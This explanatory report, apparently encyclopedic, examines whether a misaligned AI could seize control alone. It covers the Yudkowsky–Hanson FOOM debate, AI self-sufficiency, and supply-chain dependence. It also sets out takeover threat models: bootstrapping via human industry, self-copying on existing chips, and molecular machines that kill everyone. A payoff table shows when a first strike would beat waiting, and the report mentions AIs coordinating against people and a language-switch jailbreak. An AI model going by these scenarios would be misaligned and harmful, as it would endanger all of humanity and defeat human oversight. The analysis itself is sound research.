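# Would a misaligned AI have to seize control by itself? Runaway self-improvement, supply chains and the case for a first strike

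## What the dispute is about and the terms it needs

An AI takeover is a hypothetical event in which AI systems gain irreversible control over human affairs. Alan Turing, I. J. Good and Norbert Wiener raised worries of this kind in the early decades of computing. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of research on general-purpose AI, finds that some experts consider such scenarios implausible, while others think they could end in human extinction.

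Much of that disagreement is about whether engineers can give a powerful AI the right goals. A narrower dispute is about whether a very capable AI that already has the wrong goals could overpower everyone else by itself, and whether killing the people able to stop it would be its best move. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, has argued for almost two decades that a sufficiently capable AI could kill everyone and probably would. The economist Robin Hanson, who debated Yudkowsky in 2008, thinks no single system would get far enough ahead of the rest to do so. Other sceptics point out that an AI depends on power stations and factories that people run, or argue that it would gain more by waiting or trading than by attacking.

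### Misaligned AI, and why power would be useful to it

A *misaligned AI* is an AI whose goals differ from what its makers and users want, in ways that affect what it does. Here, an AI has a goal if it behaves as if it wanted something, whatever does or does not go on inside it. *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus 2025), a review of Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, repeats the book's example of a chess engine, which defends its pieces, lays traps and wins, as if it wanted to win. An AI can end up with the wrong goal by accident. The *International AI Safety Report* describes an experiment in which researchers trained an AI agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot.

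Researchers also use "misaligned" for much milder faults, such as a chatbot that threatens its users. *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (2026) separates out the sense that matters for takeover, in which a misaligned system is one that optimizes for undesirable effects in the real world.

This definition doesn't mention power, but a misaligned AI may seek power as a means to its goals. Bales, in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* (2025), takes power to be, roughly, whatever helps a wide variety of agents pursue a wide variety of objectives, which includes money, computers and energy supplies. Having more of these helps with almost any ambitious goal, and an AI can achieve almost none of its goals once someone switches it off. So an AI that picks its actions for their effect on its goal has a reason to gather resources and keep running, even if it doesn't value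 power for its own sake. Writers on AI safety call this *instrumental convergence*. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) concludes that AI systems whose goals conflict with human interests may prefer a world in which they are fully in control. Dung goes further in *The argument for near-term human disempowerment through AI*, claiming that a misaligned AI will try to disempower humanity because doing so is useful for a large range of misaligned goals.

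That inference is hasty. An act can serve a goal and still be a poor choice, because it will probably fail or because something safer works nearly as well. Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence*, call this line of thought the Problem of Power-Seeking and present it as holding only under certain assumptions. Bales guesses that AI will not seek power insatiably. Whether anyone will build a misaligned AI has a large literature of its own. This report assumes misalignment without arguing for it.

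### Speed, lead and self-sufficiency

*Takeoff* is the passage from roughly human-level AI to AI far beyond it. According to Hanson's review on the blog Overcoming Bias, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) calls a takeoff fast if it lasts minutes, hours or days, moderate if it lasts months or years, and slow if it lasts decades or centuries. Usage varies, so it helps to check how long a takeoff the writer means. LessWrong's *AI Takeoff*, a glossary entry on a forum where much of this debate took place, counts a takeoff of a few years, which Bostrom would call moderate, as "soft", the usual synonym for slow.

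An *intelligence explosion* is a feedback loop in which AI improves AI ever faster. Bales describes two loops that might drive one: AI tools help people build better AI tools, and profits from AI pay for more research. Diminishing returns could stall either. Such a loop could run inside one system or across an industry, with every firm gaining.

*FOOM* is the local and very quick version, in which one AI's ability increases sharply over weeks or less and leaves everyone else far behind. In Overcoming Bias' *Foom Justifies AI Risk Efforts Now* (2017), Hanson described a team, tiny on a world scale, that finds a big improvement to its AI's design. The improved system helps the team find more improvements, and within hours to months it outperforms the rest of the world at some key task, such as innovating or stealing resources. A person can believe that machines will soon be far smarter than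 people, and that they will speed up the whole economy, without believing in FOOM. Believing in FOOM also means believing that one small project could outrun everyone else, including other AI projects. The exact speed matters less. In *What I Think, If Not Why* (2008), Yudkowsky held that the argument would still hold if FOOM took two years.

If the gap becomes large enough for one actor to defeat all the others together, that actor has a *decisive strategic advantage*. Bostrom thought the first project to complete a takeoff would probably gain one, unless the leading projects had collaborated extensively beforehand.

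The debate also needs the term *self-sufficient AI*, which Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the evaluation group METR, defined in the newsletter Planned Obsolescence in January 2026. It means AI systems with enough machinery to maintain and copy themselves indefinitely if every human died. This includes the chips, the industry that makes and powers them, and the robots that could repair and extend that industry, down to mining the quartz for new silicon wafers. Skill alone would not meet the definition, because an AI might know how to run a power station and still lose its electricity if the people doing the physical work died and it could not build and deploy robots in time.

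Cotra later split the milestone into grades in Planned Obsolescence. AI reaches *adequacy* in a field when it can make any progress without people, *parity* when removing the AI would slow the field more than removing the people, and *supremacy* when people only hinder the work. She grades AI research separately from AI production, the whole chain of chips, factories and power plants. An AI could therefore reach supremacy in research while production would still stop without human labor. Researchers and commentators disagree about how long that state would last. The views in *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?* (Cotra and Lee, 2026) range from "nearly imminent" self-sufficiency to the journalist Timothy B. Lee's view that it may never come.

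### The argument in four steps

With these terms in hand, the disputed argument runs as follows.

1. **Lead.** One AI gains a very large lead over everyone else.
2. **Independence.** It can turn that lead into physical power without human help.
3. **Threat.** Other actors, human and AI, threaten it or hold what it wants.
4. **Strike.** So disabling or killing them is its best move.

Nintil's *Set Sail For Fail?* divides the standard case for AI risk into the possibility of advanced AI, its misalignment and its eventual victory, and observes that writers often assert the victory without much detail. The boldest claim that an AI could win without relying on people is in Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin* (2022), which argues that a powerful enough mind with a modest channel to the outside world could easily "bootstrap to overpowering capabilities independent of human infrastructure". *Bootstrapping* means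 using a small foothold to build greater capacity, then using that capacity to build more. Yudkowsky also reckons that two years after the leading actor is able to destroy the world, five others will be able to as well. This is a reason to expect threats from rivals, because people who can build one dangerous AI can build a second with different goals.

The steps are harder to reconcile than the list suggests. A larger lead leaves the AI less threatened by others, so it has less need for a *first strike*, a preemptive attempt to disable or kill those who could stop it. With a smaller lead, the AI has more to fear but is also less likely to win. A defender of the argument has to show that the lead is big enough for the strike to succeed and the threat serious enough to make it worthwhile, or else give a different reason for the killing.

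Four positions have grown up around these steps.

| Position | Lead | Independence | Threat | Strike |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A capable AI could take over alone | Accepts | Accepts | Accepts | Accepts |
| No single AI would get far enough ahead | Denies | Leaves open | Accepts, and sees rival AIs as a check | Denies: one AI among many would probably lose |
| An AI would die without human supply chains | Can accept | Denies | Accepts: people hold what the AI runs on | Denies: killing people would be suicide |
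| An AI could gain power without a sudden seizure | Can accept | Can accept | Accepts, but sees possible partners too | Denies: waiting or bargaining pays better |

The denials vary in strength. Paul Christiano, who took over from Hanson as the best-known defender of gradual change, still gave a fast takeoff about one chance in three, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*. The *supply-chain argument* is that an AI that depends on human labour for power, repairs and chips would destroy itself by killing people. It holds only until AI becomes self-sufficient, so it is partly a claim about when that will happen. People who expect AI to rise to power gradually can still consider it dangerous. They expect the AI to do better by being patient or by reaching a *settlement*, an arrangement in which it and other actors divide power or resources without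 fighting, and some settlements could leave people with very little.

### Takeover, sudden takeover and extinction

A reader who rejects one of the four steps has not ruled out AI takeover. People in this debate often conflate three claims: that AI could take over, that a single AI would do so alone and suddenly, and that it would kill everyone.

An AI takeover need not be sudden or the work of a single system. Bales allows that several systems, each better than people in a different domain, could cooperate to seize power. Nintil's essay assumes no runaway self-improvement or exotic new technology, and still finds plenty of risk from AI's speed, memory and planning alone. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) argues that enough disruption could cause people to lose control without any AI gaining it.

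Authors also define "takeover" differently. In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt counts only cases where misaligned AIs seize effectively all power, and excludes power they acquire by trading with people and largely keeping their side of the deals. People might find power gained this way just as hard to reverse. The broader definition covers irreversible control gained by any route, including trade.

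The claim that humanity would go extinct goes further still. Bales distinguishes three ways people could lose power and stay alive. Under *domination*, AI systems hold illegitimate power over what people do. Under *incapacitation*, people can no longer build a decent life, with food, shelter and company. Under *disenfranchisement*, humanity has no say in where civilisation goes, even if people live comfortably. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) likewise holds that even an irreversible loss of control will not always end in extinction. Cotra points out that AI systems could firmly control the world while still relying on people for key physical tasks, which would give them a strong reason to keep those people alive.

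Greenblatt guesses that an AI takeover would have a 25% chance of causing human extinction, and he expects it to kill about half of all people. He warns that these numbers come from low-effort notes on a very speculative topic. The AI might kill people to win or keep power, its industry might later destroy the conditions they need to live, or it might have some goal that involves harming them. Only killing to win or keep power is a first strike. Greenblatt thinks industry is the most likely cause of extinction, but that a slight concern for human life might prevent it, since sparing people would probably delay the AI's expansion by less than a month and reduce the resources it could eventually reach by well under a billionth. According to The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?*, Yudkowsky and Soares hold that most courses open to a superhuman AI would kill everyone as a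 side effect, whether by using up the oxygen, producing too much waste heat or making sure that nobody builds another AI. Someone could agree with all of that and still doubt that an AI would gain by attacking early.

Conversely, an AI that killed everyone before it could maintain itself would cause human extinction and then, in Cotra's account, stop functioning too.

### What "best move" means

"Best move" in the last step can have a strong meaning or a weak one. In game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, a *dominant strategy* is a choice that does better than every alternative no matter what the other actors do. The table below illustrates this with invented scores, out of 100, for how well the AI's goals fare.

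| | Others move against the AI | Others leave it alone |
|---|---|---|
| **The AI strikes** | 40 | 70 |
| **The AI waits** | 0 | 60 |

Striking gets the AI 40 rather than 0 if the others are about to shut it down, and 70 rather than 60 if they mean to leave it alone. Striking is better in both cases, so the AI doesn't need to guess what the others intend. A promise or show of goodwill would change its choice only if it also changed these numbers.

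The 60 rises to 90 if people who leave the AI alone also keep its power stations running and trade with it. Striking is still better in the left-hand column, but waiting is now better in the right-hand one, so the AI's choice depends on how likely it thinks people are to move against it. If it puts that probability at *p*, striking is worth 40*p* + 70(1 − *p*) on average and waiting is worth 90(1 − *p*). Striking is better only when *p* is above one third, so an AI that feared people enough would attack even if it had the same goals as one that trusted them and waited.

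The table also makes the case for striking look stronger than it is, because it includes only one alternative. A real system could also bargain, hide, or gather influence slowly, and a strike would be dominant only if it beat each of those options in every circumstance. Calling a first strike the AI's dominant strategy is therefore a much stronger claim than saying that an AI might do well to attack in some situations.

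Hanson described a choice of the weaker kind in 2008, in a comment on one of Yudkowsky's posts. A dozen people stand around a pedestal holding a ring that will make its first wearer all-powerful. Hanson said he would grab the ring only if he believed that the group could not make a deal, that someone else was about to take it, and that this person would use it worse than he would. He added that the others might see this as an act of war and kill him before he reached it.

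## The case that a capable AI could take over alone

Yudkowsky and Hanson debated this question in a long series of posts on Overcoming Bias in late 2008, with guest posts by Carl Shulman and James Miller. They debated it again in person in June 2011 at Jane Street, a trading firm, and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) later published both exchanges as a book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). The audience at Jane Street voted on whether the first movers in an intelligence explosion would soon dominate more of the world than the first movers in farming and industry had. Yudkowsky argued that they would, while Hanson thought they probably wouldn't but that the possibility was likely enough for someone to work on.

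Yudkowsky has since restated the case with Soares, MIRI's president. Steven Byrnes, a physicist who now works on AI safety, accepts much of it for a different reason. He expects the most dangerous AI to be a kind nobody has invented yet.

### Why improvement would compound

Yudkowsky's argument starts from a difference between AI and earlier sources of progress. Natural selection produced better brains, but this did not make natural selection itself work any better. Humans then used their brains to accumulate knowledge, but did not use that knowledge to redesign their brains. An AI that could rewrite its own methods of thinking would be improving its ability to make further improvements.

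In *Hard Takeoff* (2008), Yudkowsky uses two equations to contrast steady improvement with self-improvement. Let *y* be ability and *t* time. If an improver of constant skill works on a system, ability grows linearly, as *y* = *mt*, where *m* is the rate of improvement. If the system improves itself, and does so better the more able it is, then d*y*/d*t* = *my* and ability grows exponentially, as *y* = exp(*mt*). Yudkowsky compares the two cases to an investor who holds a fixed number of bonds and one who spends the interest on more bonds. A 1998 post to the Extropians mailing list, *Re: Singularity*, had already used the same kind of feedback equation to answer a sceptic who saw nothing in history to support "AI gods in a few weeks".

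Yudkowsky expected a real AI's progress to depart from the smooth curve, because feedback would magnify every bottleneck, sudden insight and lucky find. He predicted that the loop would either peter out, because improvements stopped leading to further improvements, or run away. He thought a gradual rise was unlikely because it would need returns that diminished at exactly the right rate.

One reader of the post correctly objected that *m* can take any value, so the equation doesn't distinguish fast growth from slow. Ability doubles about once a year if *m* is 0.7 per year, and about once a day if *m* is 0.7 per day. Another reader asked how Yudkowsky could rule out a six-month takeoff while admitting that he couldn't predict the curve. He replied that predicting the exact path of the asteroid Apophis is hard, but estimating the size of the small region it must pass through to hit Earth is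 easier. Similarly, he argued, the speeds that people would find comfortable are a small part of all the possible speeds, so an AI's progress will probably be either too slow to notice or too fast to follow.

That reply assumes that the AI's speed doesn't depend on human speed. The same reader answered that it does, at least early on, because people do all the work of improving the AI until it becomes very capable, and they still build its parts for a while afterwards. So Yudkowsky's argument is strongest once an AI already does most of the research on its successors, and much weaker for the years before that.

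Yudkowsky used "fast" to mean hours or weeks rather than years or decades, though he allowed that a FOOM of two years would still make his point. The record since 2008 does not support the shorter figures. In *More Was Possible* (2025), a review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book in the magazine Asterisk, Collier recalls Yudkowsky's prediction that AI would spend almost no time between the level of a village idiot and that of Einstein. AI has spent years in between. This counts against his view that the range of human intelligence is narrow. It is weaker evidence about the self-improvement feedback loop, because people were still doing most of the research then.

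Yudkowsky never based his whole case on self-improvement, either. *Hard Takeoff* calls it the biggest reason to expect a sudden jump, but far from the only one. Humans and chimpanzees share about 95% of their DNA, yet only humans built a civilization. In *Cascades, Cycles, Insight* (2008), he guesses that one improvement led to another in our ancestors, with better modelling of other minds leading to better modelling of their own, and so on. He says this "lightly suggests" that general intelligence has a threshold past which a mind suddenly becomes far more useful. He also thought that computers had advanced far beyond the theory of how to make them think, so the hardware needed to run the right program might already exist. Either the threshold or the existing hardware could give one project a sudden lead without runaway self-improvement.

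### Why the lead would stay with one project

Hanson opened the 2008 debate with an imaginary company, UberTool, which uses its tools to improve its tools and keeps the results secret until it can take over most industries. He asked why a self-improving AI was any more plausible, and offered Douglas Engelbart as a test case. Engelbart's team also planned to build tools that would help it build better tools. It pioneered the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing in the 1960s, but lost most of its funding in the early 1970s.

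Yudkowsky's answer was based on what he called "recursivity", the speed at which a competitor's output becomes an input to its own work. Engelbart's engineers got better tools but kept the same brains, whereas an AI project produces a better AI, which can then take over the engineering. Hanson and Yudkowsky record that he thought recursivity, along with the advantage that early wins give in later rounds, explained why human brains took over the world and Engelbart did not. He added that an AI that got hold of large amounts of poorly defended computing power could keep other AIs from using it.

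At Jane Street he described his scenario with a borrowed phrase, "a brain in a box in a basement". A small team has a few deep insights, combines them with published research, and builds an AI able to reprogram itself. The rest of the world doesn't catch up because AI projects trade so little with each other. A country that cut itself off from world trade would soon be poor, but he said an AI team that used only published work and its own code would suffer no comparable loss. He compared AI projects to species, whose members share genes with each other but not with other species.

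This explains why rivals might not benefit from the leader's progress, but not why they would be far behind to begin with. If progress comes in many small steps, several projects can separately reach about the same level, and a secretive one may fall behind those that copy each other. A local takeoff needs a large step as well as little sharing, so the argument still depends on the threshold and the feedback loop. Yudkowsky seems to have recognized this. *New report* (2013), which announces his long paper on the economics of an intelligence explosion, lists among its questions whether a FOOM would happen in one project or across the whole economy, and describes the minimal conditions for starting one as a "great open uncertainty".

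### Overpowering capability without human infrastructure

*The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* (2023), a shorter statement of the same outlook, argues that an AI far better at science than humans would gain a decisive advantage over them through what it could invent. The essay lists many separate ways AI could surpass human scientists, such as speed, a larger working memory, better mathematics and the option of adding hardware. It holds that any one would be enough, so AI could stay near the human level while people adapted only if every one of these advantages fell short.

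Its evidence comes partly from the board game Go, where AI went within a year from losing to professionals to beating all of them. *AGI Ruin* likewise cites AlphaZero, a program that surpassed all human knowledge of the game after about a day of playing against itself. But these periods cover only the last stage of progress. A commenter on Byrnes's essay on FOOM points out that programs took many years to cross the whole range of human play, in chess as well as Go. The reasoning also has a gap. Speed or memory might let an AI out-think every scientist, but its inventions would still have to be tested and built.

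*AGI Ruin* argues in its second point that a mind with "sufficiently high cognitive powers" could build what it needs to become independent of human infrastructure. Elsewhere in the essay, Yudkowsky suggests that a mind much smarter than ours would probably need no more contact with the world than producing text for people to read. If "sufficiently" means "smart enough to do this", the claim is true by definition, and it is only interesting if the AIs that people are likely to build would be that smart.

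Yudkowsky gives an example of how an AI could take over alone. The AI designs molecular machines and gets people who don't know who they are working for to make the first ones. Those machines build better ones, which copy themselves using sunlight and the elements in air, spread everywhere and kill everyone at the same moment. He calls this a lower bound on what a superhuman mind could do, not a prediction, since such a mind might find a much better plan. The example answers the objection that nobody can say what an AI smarter than any human would do. If a plan that a human thought of would be enough, nobody needs to know the AI's real plan to conclude that it could take over.

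It also means that refuting the example doesn't refute the claim, since the AI might have another plan. But the claim would then have no concrete support, so it still matters whether the example would work.

Yudkowsky says that detailed analysis supports the physics. On the design problem, he recalls critics who doubted that even a superintelligence could predict how proteins fold without planet-sized computers, and notes that they went quiet after AlphaFold 2, an AI system that predicts protein structures. That is a fair point, but predicting a protein's shape is a much smaller task than designing a working machine. Collier reports that the biologists she consulted were extremely sceptical that an AI could do this kind of engineering without many rounds of slow experiments. The AI might lack the data, or its simulations might be too crude. She allows that the biologists may be wrong, but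 she objects that Yudkowsky and Soares treat the matter as too obvious to need an argument.

Other critics accept that an AI could build the machines but ask how it would survive after using them. *AGI Ruin* compares losing to such an AI with everybody on Earth falling over dead within the same second. AI Impacts, a research group, replies that both sides can lose a conflict, and that if everyone in a society like ours died suddenly, the AI would probably doom itself too. *One Does Not Simply Replace the Humans*, an essay responding to the second point of *AGI Ruin*, objects that an AI could not simply replace the people it depends on. Yudkowsky claims that an AI could become independent of human infrastructure, but his example ends with everyone dead and includes no way to generate electricity for the AI's computers or make new chips.

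A defender can reply that machines that copy themselves from sunlight and air would not need factories or a power grid, and that if they could build their own bodies, perhaps they could build computers too. That is reasonable if the machines are general-purpose manufacturers. But building computers requires much more of them than killing does, and the physical lower bound Yudkowsky appeals to would then have to cover a whole industrial economy.

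### Borrowing human machines first

*Wouldn't AI need to grow into a whole civilization*, an entry in the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), argues that an AI could leave independence from humans until last, when it would be easier to achieve. Yudkowsky and Soares guess that an AI could use human infrastructure for as long as it took to develop something better. It would run on our computers and take control of existing industrial machines. It could use today's robots to build better robot factories and today's laboratories to develop its own biotechnology, until it no longer needed anything from us.

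The entry also answers the objection that conquering the world takes a civilization, not just one clever mind. Raising and training a person takes decades, but anyone with enough computers can copy a finished AI immediately. The entry estimates that about 200,000 copies of OpenAI's GPT-5 were running at once in August 2025. It gives little weight to the comparison with a population, because a copy of an AI is not much like a person, but uses it to argue that once AI is capable enough for a million copies to take over, a million copies would soon exist.

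An AI could copy itself faster than it could build machines. According to the entry, more computers can be built "at the speed of industry". A million copies running on existing computers could do a great deal of planning in an afternoon, but the robot factories would still need steel, sites and time. The entry's argument for bootstrapping is that humans began naked on the savannah and built an industrial civilization, and an AI would start with our industry already in place. This is a good reason to think that bootstrapping is possible, but weaker evidence of how long it would take, since our own version took tens of thousands of years.

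This is a better argument than the one from molecular machines because it doesn't require the AI to replace the world's industry all at once. But the AI depends on people in the meantime, and the longer that lasts, the more chances they have to notice something wrong. The AI also can't kill them while it still needs them, a point made in both the supplement and the supply-chain argument. The two differ on what the AI does during that period, and on whether people would knowingly or unknowingly help it.

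"Alone" therefore has two meanings in this debate. An AI might take over without any human allies who understood what they were helping, but still rely on millions of people going to work as usual. Or it might not need human labour at all. The supplement defends the first possibility and predicts that the second will follow.

### An AI that needs very little computing power

In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), Byrnes still thinks superintelligence will come from a small project like Yudkowsky's basement one, even though companies now train language models in enormous data centres. He expects that language models will never become superintelligent, and that researchers will eventually find a different kind of AI that learns the way the human brain does.

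Byrnes's evidence that such a thing is possible is the human brain. He thinks the cortex, the brain's outer layer, is more or less one learning method repeated many times. The instructions for building a brain fit in a fairly small genome. Evolution never prepared it for science or rocketry, yet people learned to do both with that same brain design. He infers that a "simple(ish) core of intelligence" exists and that nobody has discovered it yet.

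From this he guesses that an AI as capable and as fast as a person would need about as much computing power as one gaming graphics card provides, even for its training. That would be a thousandth of what OpenAI used to train GPT-4. He also thinks that getting from the first impressive version to superintelligence would take only zero to 30 person-years of research, spread over two calendar years at most. *AI 2027*, a forecast of rapid progress with language models, puts millions of person-years of research in the same gap.

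If Byrnes is right, takeoff would be abrupt even without self-improvement. He explains this with a rough formula from Bostrom:

speed of improvement = effort spent on improving the AI ÷ difficulty of improving it

In the usual account of an intelligence explosion, improving AI gets harder, but AI adds so much research effort that progress speeds up anyway. Byrnes expects improvement to stay easy throughout, so a small human team putting in ordinary effort would reach superintelligence quickly. An AI that could do brilliant research on itself would only shorten an already short period. He therefore disagrees with Yudkowsky, who he thinks has put too much emphasis on AI doing AI research.

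The low hardware figure also means that developers would have little need to sell early versions to pay for computers, so the public might never see one. Inspecting data centres would be of little use. The chips already in the world would be enough for an escaped AI to run hundreds of millions of copies of itself at human level, which is one reason Byrnes expects it to be able to survive without people almost from the start. He thinks it would be dangerous even if it could not, since it could gain power first and then let the world build chips and robots for a few decades.

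Cheap AI would also be cheap for rivals to train. Byrnes expects that tens of thousands of actors could train such an AI once the method was known, so a lead would last only if the leader used it quickly. He thinks it would, because the first such AI would arrive in a world full of unexploited opportunities, such as unprotected computers and profitable business that nobody has thought of, and each one it took would help it take more. He doesn't think weaker AIs deployed beforehand would use them all up, because a much smarter system would see opportunities they had missed. His premise therefore supports both the lead and the threat from rivals, and the four-step argument needs both.

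The argument depends on its premise, however, which Byrnes says he isn't defending in full. The long reply beneath his essay gives the best reason for doubt. Somebody will probably train a less efficient version on a much larger cluster more than a year before anyone can train a superintelligence on a gaming card. Developers would combine that version with language models wherever this helped. The brain-like method might have a simple core and still take years to get working, as language models did. According to the reply, a 30-page guide could explain much of how language models work, but finding out what to put in it took a great deal of research. Byrnes can't see what could slow progress down once the core is known. The reply suggests inefficiency, which researchers would have to remove bit by bit. In a note added in July 2026, Byrnes answers that the long series of efficiency gains in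 language models came largely from their reliance on huge amounts of data and computing, a reliance that brain-like AI would not share.

Byrnes's low opinion of language models looks less justified than it did. In 2025 he expected them to remain research aids, comparable to search engines. In February 2026 he conceded that their abilities would probably have surprised him, though he still thought they would never match the human brain in some respects. A kind of AI that needs less computing power could still exist, but the progress of language models makes it less likely to emerge into a world with nothing comparable. Byrnes expects such an AI to gain a decisive advantage easily, which depends on it being far ahead of existing AI.

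### Whether the case needs FOOM

Yudkowsky and Soares's book prompted the same dispute without Byrnes's premise. Collier's review called fast takeoff a key part of MIRI's story and complained that the book gives it only two sentences in the introduction. Yudkowsky and Soares say humanity gets only one try at making a superintelligence safe. Collier thinks this follows only if present systems are so unlike the dangerous one that we can learn nothing from studying them. If progress is continuous, even if fairly fast, she expects more than one try.

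Harms, in *Contra Collier on IABIED* (2025), replied from inside MIRI that FOOM is likely enough but that the case doesn't rest on it. The fictional takeover in the middle of the book deliberately follows an AI, Sable, that can't improve itself much and becomes vastly superintelligent only after people have lost control. The case doesn't require a single AI either. The book says the story could have been about thousands of superhuman AIs, all waiting until a change of strategy would succeed militarily. Harms also denies that "one try" has anything to do with speed. If a killer asteroid is approaching and there is time for one attempt to deflect it, everything we know about spacecraft is useful, but we still get only one attempt.

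Collier then conceded that she had picked the most extreme wording and that "FOOM" was inaccurate, but she maintained that the story needs "a pretty radical discontinuity" between the first dangerous AI and everything before it. In her reading, Sable thinks overnight and comes out with a new ability and desire to escape, and the means to take over the world within months. Another participant thought this unfair to the book, since Sable came from three engineering advances, roughly as many as separated GPT-4 from GPT-5, and the book mentions earlier AIs with similar thoughts. Collier answered that this made the book's account inconsistent, because if Sable only does more intensely what earlier models did, the lessons from those models should help to contain it.

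The book has a partial answer to that. In late 2022 companies trained chatbots in English to refuse requests for drug recipes, but in 2024 users could still get around the training by asking in Portuguese. So a safeguard can fail after a very small change, without any radical discontinuity. But that failure was harmless, and the companies could fix it. A failure is final only if the AI can win before anyone corrects the mistake.

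The two sides mean different things by a jump. Yudkowsky argued in 2008 that AI progress would suddenly speed up. Harms's argument needs only a threshold, the point at which an attempt to take over would succeed. Harms suggests that AIs below it might not scheme, because scheming would get them nothing, and that the first one above it might be the first to try. AI could reach such a threshold after decades of slow progress, so Harms is right that the danger can remain without runaway self-improvement. Collier is right that the threshold depends on the defenders as well as on the AI, which is why she calls taking over the world a "two-place function". She expects a wide range of AIs that outdo human experts but can't beat everyone unaided. Slow progress gives the defenders time to improve, and some of them will have strong AIs of their own.

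Her remaining disagreement is largely about confidence. She would accept that building superintelligence carries an unacceptably high chance of killing everyone, but not that it certainly would. The book's title makes the stronger claim, and defending it requires ruling out far more possibilities.

Removing FOOM weakens the claim about the AI's lead more than any other step in the argument. Some other sudden advance, such as the one Byrnes describes, could still put one AI far ahead of the rest. Otherwise many AIs must hold the lead together, and the story of thousands of AIs waiting for their chance to act assumes that they would side with each other against people. They would need to agree on when to act and how to divide the world afterwards, and any of them might do better by warning us about the others. Yudkowsky and Soares may have good reasons to expect the AIs to cooperate, but that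 cooperation is an additional premise, needed to replace the one FOOM supplied.

An AI could still become independent of humans without runaway self-improvement, because an AI that uses human industry needs time more than it needs a great leap in intelligence. It would also still be under threat, since slower improvement leaves people able to switch AIs off for longer and gives rival projects more time to build AIs with other goals.

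The case for a first strike holds only in part. In the book's alternative story, thousands of AIs wait until force would work, and an AI that depends on human power stations has reason to wait until it can run its own. Attacking might then be the best move available. But attacking is far from a dominant strategy, because the same AIs did better by waiting until then.

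## The case that no single AI would get far enough ahead

Hanson and Yudkowsky agreed in 2008 that machine intelligence would make the economy grow very quickly, but they disagreed about who would drive that growth. Hanson expected AIs, their owners and the businesses around them to improve together by using each other's work, so that no single project could defeat all the others. Christiano later reached a similar view through a different argument and proposed a way to test it.

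### Many small innovations, widely shared

In his exchange with Yudkowsky, Hanson observed that people use tools to make better tools, and that sometimes a group of tools improve one another unusually fast. He said these bursts usually end quickly, and he counted no more than three in human history that had substantially changed the growth rate of the world economy. He did not think that Engelbart's team had failed for want of a few key ideas. He thought that even if they had traveled forward in time to see modern software, it would have made little difference, because a useful tool also needs thousands of small insights, which usually build up across a large community of makers and users.

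He also thought that most human power comes from "content", the knowledge, designs and working habits that people have accumulated over history. At Jane Street he imagined giving some people better-designed brains and leaving them in a forest, cut off from everyone else. He expected the rest of us to outcompete them. Yudkowsky's basement project would be in the same position if it relied only on itself. If it bought what it needed from others, its suppliers would gain too.

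Hanson then asked what makes the best firm in a market much better than the second best. The gap tends to be wide when quality depends on a few crucial choices, or when winning once makes it easier to win again. It tends to be narrow when firms buy from each other, follow common standards and can't keep secrets. Our form of life seems to have wiped out every other form on Earth, but the gains from farming and industry spread much more evenly. Hanson thought this was mainly because information had come to leak more easily. Yudkowsky accepted all of Hanson's factors and added some of his own, including recursivity. The two largely agreed on which factors mattered but disagreed about what AI would be like.

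Hanson restated the case in 2011, after the Jane Street debate. He wrote that powerful new designs were rare and that AI mostly advanced when cheaper hardware let people apply old methods more vigorously. He still expected superintelligence, but thought its abilities would come mainly from vast content and computing power. In 2017 AlphaGo Zero became superhuman at Go without studying any human games, and Yudkowsky counted this as evidence for his side. Hanson replied that it was very small evidence, because his view had always allowed narrow tools to progress quickly without much content.

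### How the 2008 predictions turned out

About fifteen years after the debate, when GPT-4 was the leading model, *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* searched the book for predictions that later events had tested. It compared the debaters by whose view would have left a believer less surprised by those events.

| Question | Yudkowsky | Hanson | Who did better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Was Cyc, a hand-built database of facts, a promising route to AI? | No | Yes | Yudkowsky |
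| Would AI arrive before emulations, which are scanned human brains run on computers? | Probably | Slightly more likely not | Yudkowsky, by a little |
| Could different AIs easily share what they had learned? | No | Yes, as designs converged | Hanson |
| Would improvements in one project help others? | Mostly not | Yes | Hanson |
| Would algorithms matter much more than computing power? | Yes | No | Hanson |
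| Would progress come from a few big insights? | Yes, perhaps ten | No, from many small ones | Hanson, on one reading |
| Could AI do without accumulated human knowledge? | Largely | No | Unclear |

The overall verdict was that Hanson had done a little better, though a reader who weighted the questions differently might call it even or give Hanson a clear win. The questions shouldn't count equally in the argument about a lone AI, because the two that Yudkowsky won, on Cyc and emulations, have almost no bearing on whether one project could get far ahead of the others.

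The points Hanson got right do bear on whether one AI would get far ahead. In 2008 every AI project seemed to have its own design. Developers have since converged on neural networks, and largely on one type, the transformer, so a better transformer helps with speech, images and text alike. The computing power used in large training runs also doubled roughly every six months from 2012 to 2020, whereas Yudkowsky had guessed that a desktop computer from 2008, or even 1996, could run a mind about as smart as a human's. A project that needs as much hardware as these training runs is expensive to start and hard to hide.

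Commenters disputed some of the scoring. One argued that two language models can't really exchange what they know, except by training on each other's output. Another pointed out that developers mostly train each new system afresh, which would have surprised Hanson, and gave Yudkowsky clear credit for expecting AI to come soon and to be very general. These are fair objections about sharing learned knowledge, but they are weaker against the claim that methods spread, since people copy the methods. Yudkowsky can still say that the copying will stop mattering once an AI does its own research, and no result before then could refute that claim.

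### Christiano's doubling test

Christiano predicted, according to Astral Codex Ten's summary of his 2021 exchange with Yudkowsky, that world output will double over some four-year period before it first doubles in a single year, and over some eight-year period before it first doubles in two years.

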